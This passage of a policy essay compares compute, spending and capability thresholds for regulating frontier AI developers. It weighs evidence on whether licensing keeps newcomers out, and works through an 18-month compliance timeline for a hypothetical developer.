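There are good reasons to allow regulators to raise the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, more developers pass a fixed number of operations, and a regulator with a small staff has to spend time on models that are well behind the frontier. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 operations and reviewing it twice a year, so that officials can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pressed for an increase to ease the burden on local firms. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that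 the Commission still had not committed to an increase in April 2026.

The case for letting officials raise the thresholds but not lower them is that start-ups could trust the statute and plan around it. No official could move a company into a heavier tier by changing a number, and new burdens would need a vote in Congress. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that a definition in a statute has more democratic legitimacy than one in a regulation and is harder to challenge in court.

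Better algorithms are the main reason to allow thresholds to be lowered as well as raised. A power only to raise them would also make it more attractive to defer compliance, because a developer just above a threshold has reason to lobby for an increase before its duties begin. If it succeeded, it would avoid the cost of catching up.

The EU allows its threshold to be raised or lowered, and the Commission can also designate a single dangerous model without changing the threshold for everyone else. That seems better, because officials can correct a threshold that is too high or too low. Congress could protect start-ups by giving them 180 days' warning before a reduction, as the bill already does before an increase.

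A threshold could also move automatically. Erben and colleagues suggest setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run. Training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a model as large as today's biggest would fall below the threshold after about a year and a half, and a developer that waited until then could build one that size without the duties.

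### Firms or models?

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law should cover large AI developers as organisations and put much less weight on the properties of any one model. They give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations but outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding. They also list questions that any compute rule has to settle, such as whether computing used to generate training data counts and whether a failed run that engineers restart counts twice. Companies can exploit each answer, and different states may answer differently.

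Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. An employee might sabotage a company's safety systems, or a rival state might steal its methods. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one. Rules that apply to the company can cover all of these dangers, and a high spending threshold spares small firms. One objection is that companies would split themselves up to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience of treating such structures as a single company, and that there are too few frontier developers for one to go unnoticed.

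They concede that they have no very good answer to the worry that a spending threshold would miss dangerous models made cheaply by firms behind the frontier.

Supporters of model-based thresholds argue that they are practical. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes training compute as essential to training, objective, and possible to estimate beforehand and verify afterwards. A compute threshold applies to a new laboratory on the same terms as to Google. Maldonado accepts that some models need exceptional rules but finds no strong technical basis for the 10^26 threshold. She proposes a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would keep up to date. Sen. Warner's Secure AI Act takes a similar approach, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. It would give the government access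 to covered models without requiring government approval for their release.

Capability tests are the closest measure of a model's danger. But if a dangerous result brings heavier duties, a developer has a reason not to look for one, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out. Government testing would help, because the developer would no longer control what the tests found. A bill from Sens. Hawley and Blumenthal would require government testing of every model above a compute threshold before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

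Smith goes further and argues for licensing, potentially with separate licences for the data centre, the training run and the release. Smith argues that penalties would come too late to prevent some harms. For example, a thief could steal a model during training, before any rule about its release applied. Smith also warns that overly broad licensing could entrench a few powerful companies.

Each kind of threshold misses different developers, so legislators could combine them. A compute threshold for the basic safety duties and a spending threshold for audits would close the largest gap in the July FRONTIER text without requiring small developers to run a large company's compliance programme.

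### Do licences keep newcomers out?

Medical devices provide some of the best evidence, because the American regulator sorts them into classes by risk and requires approval for the riskiest. Ariel Dora Stern, in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), found that the first company to apply with a new kind of high-risk device waited about seven months longer for approval than the next company with a similar one. Small firms were less likely to go first. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay, and approval became much faster once the regulator published objective guidelines.

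Parker Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened after the FDA moved certain medical devices to a less strict regulatory class. More firms entered the market, and innovation rose most among small and inexperienced ones. Serious injuries and deaths from faulty devices did not measurably increase, possibly because manufacturers faced more lawsuits. This supports critics of licensing, but the FDA chose devices it already understood well, and a regulator could not do that with a new frontier model.

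Legal duties can also reduce entry, even when no licence is required. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) found that the EU's privacy law led about a third of the available apps to leave Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. The law applied to small developers as well as large ones.

But regulation doesn't explain every fall in entry. After the financial crisis, the number of new American banks dropped from over a hundred a year to almost none. Adams and Gramlich estimated in *Where Are All the New Banks?* that at least 75 per cent of the drop would have happened without the new rules, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made banking less profitable.

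The entrenchment objection is therefore sound where approval is slow or its standards are unclear. It is weaker against modest duties for frontier developers, because a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training can bear compliance costs more easily than someone selling a phone app. Stern's result also suggests that a regulator should publish its standards before it starts refusing licences. Otherwise the first applicants bear the costs while the regulator learns what to require, and in AI the newcomers among them would find those costs hardest to afford.

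### Would a single tier solve the problem?

If Congress gave every developer above 10^26 operations the same full set of duties, no frontier developer could grow first under a lighter tier, however low its revenue or spending. But one training run would then trigger all the duties, so the jump in duties at 10^26 would be much larger than it is now. Developers would have more reason to stop just short of that threshold, or to get similar results by distilling a bigger model into a smaller one.

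Lowering the threshold for heavy duties would shift the dispute to whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission uses 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but it excludes models that can do only a narrow set of tasks. A model that only transcribes speech is outside the rules even at 10^24. If heavy duties began in this range, companies would have a strong reason to present broad models as narrow ones, much as Tesla benefits from selling its software as driver assistance.

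A single tier would thus move the problem to the boundary of the licensing regime. That would still be an improvement if the developers outside were mostly harmless, which is more likely with a high compute threshold. With a low threshold, most firms at the boundary would be small and least able to afford the full programme.

### One developer over 18 months

This example assumes that the July FRONTIER text has been law for several years and that licensed verifiers are available. In month 0, a new developer starts training its first model above 10^26 operations. Its total spending reaches $1 billion in month 3, it releases the model in month 5, and its revenue passes $50 million in month 7. Spending reaches $10 billion in month 15 and revenue passes $5 billion in month 18, which puts it in the top tier.

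One remedy would move the developer up a tier when either its spending or its revenue crosses a threshold. A second, applied alongside it, would require the developer to give notice when it knows it will cross a threshold, and would start the 90-day grace period from that notice. The developer can see each crossing in its budget at least 90 days ahead.

| Duty | July FRONTIER text | Either test is enough | Either test, plus advance notice |
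|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Month 0 | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| Model report | Month 5 | Month 5 | Month 5 |
| Published framework, auditor, registration | Month 10 | Month 6 | Month 3 |
| Licensed verifier | Month 21 | Month 18 | Month 15 |
| Verifier's first report, at the latest | Month 27 | Month 24 | Month 21 |

Under the July text, the public uses the model for five months before the developer has to publish a framework. If meeting either test triggers that duty, the gap shrinks to one month. If the rules also require advance notice, the framework is due two months before release, while the developer can still change its plans. At the invented rate of $1 million a month, the seven extra months of compliance cost $7 million, less than 1 per cent of what the developer has spent by month 3. If the model fails in testing and the company closes in month 4, it will have spent about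 $1 million on compliance that the July text would not have required.

The same model would pass Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations about a tenth of the way through training. A developer that planned to sell it there would have had to notify the European Commission around month 0.

Suppose Congress also bars developers in the top tier from releasing another frontier model until a verifier has reported favourably. This developer plans its next release for month 17, and a first report takes six months. If it hires the verifier when it gives notice in month 12, the report arrives in month 18 and the release is one month late. If it waits until the duty begins in month 15, the release is four months late. For the $1 billion launch in the earlier example, a one-month delay costs up to $14.5 million and a four-month delay up to $57 million, so the developer has good reason to hire the verifier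 early.
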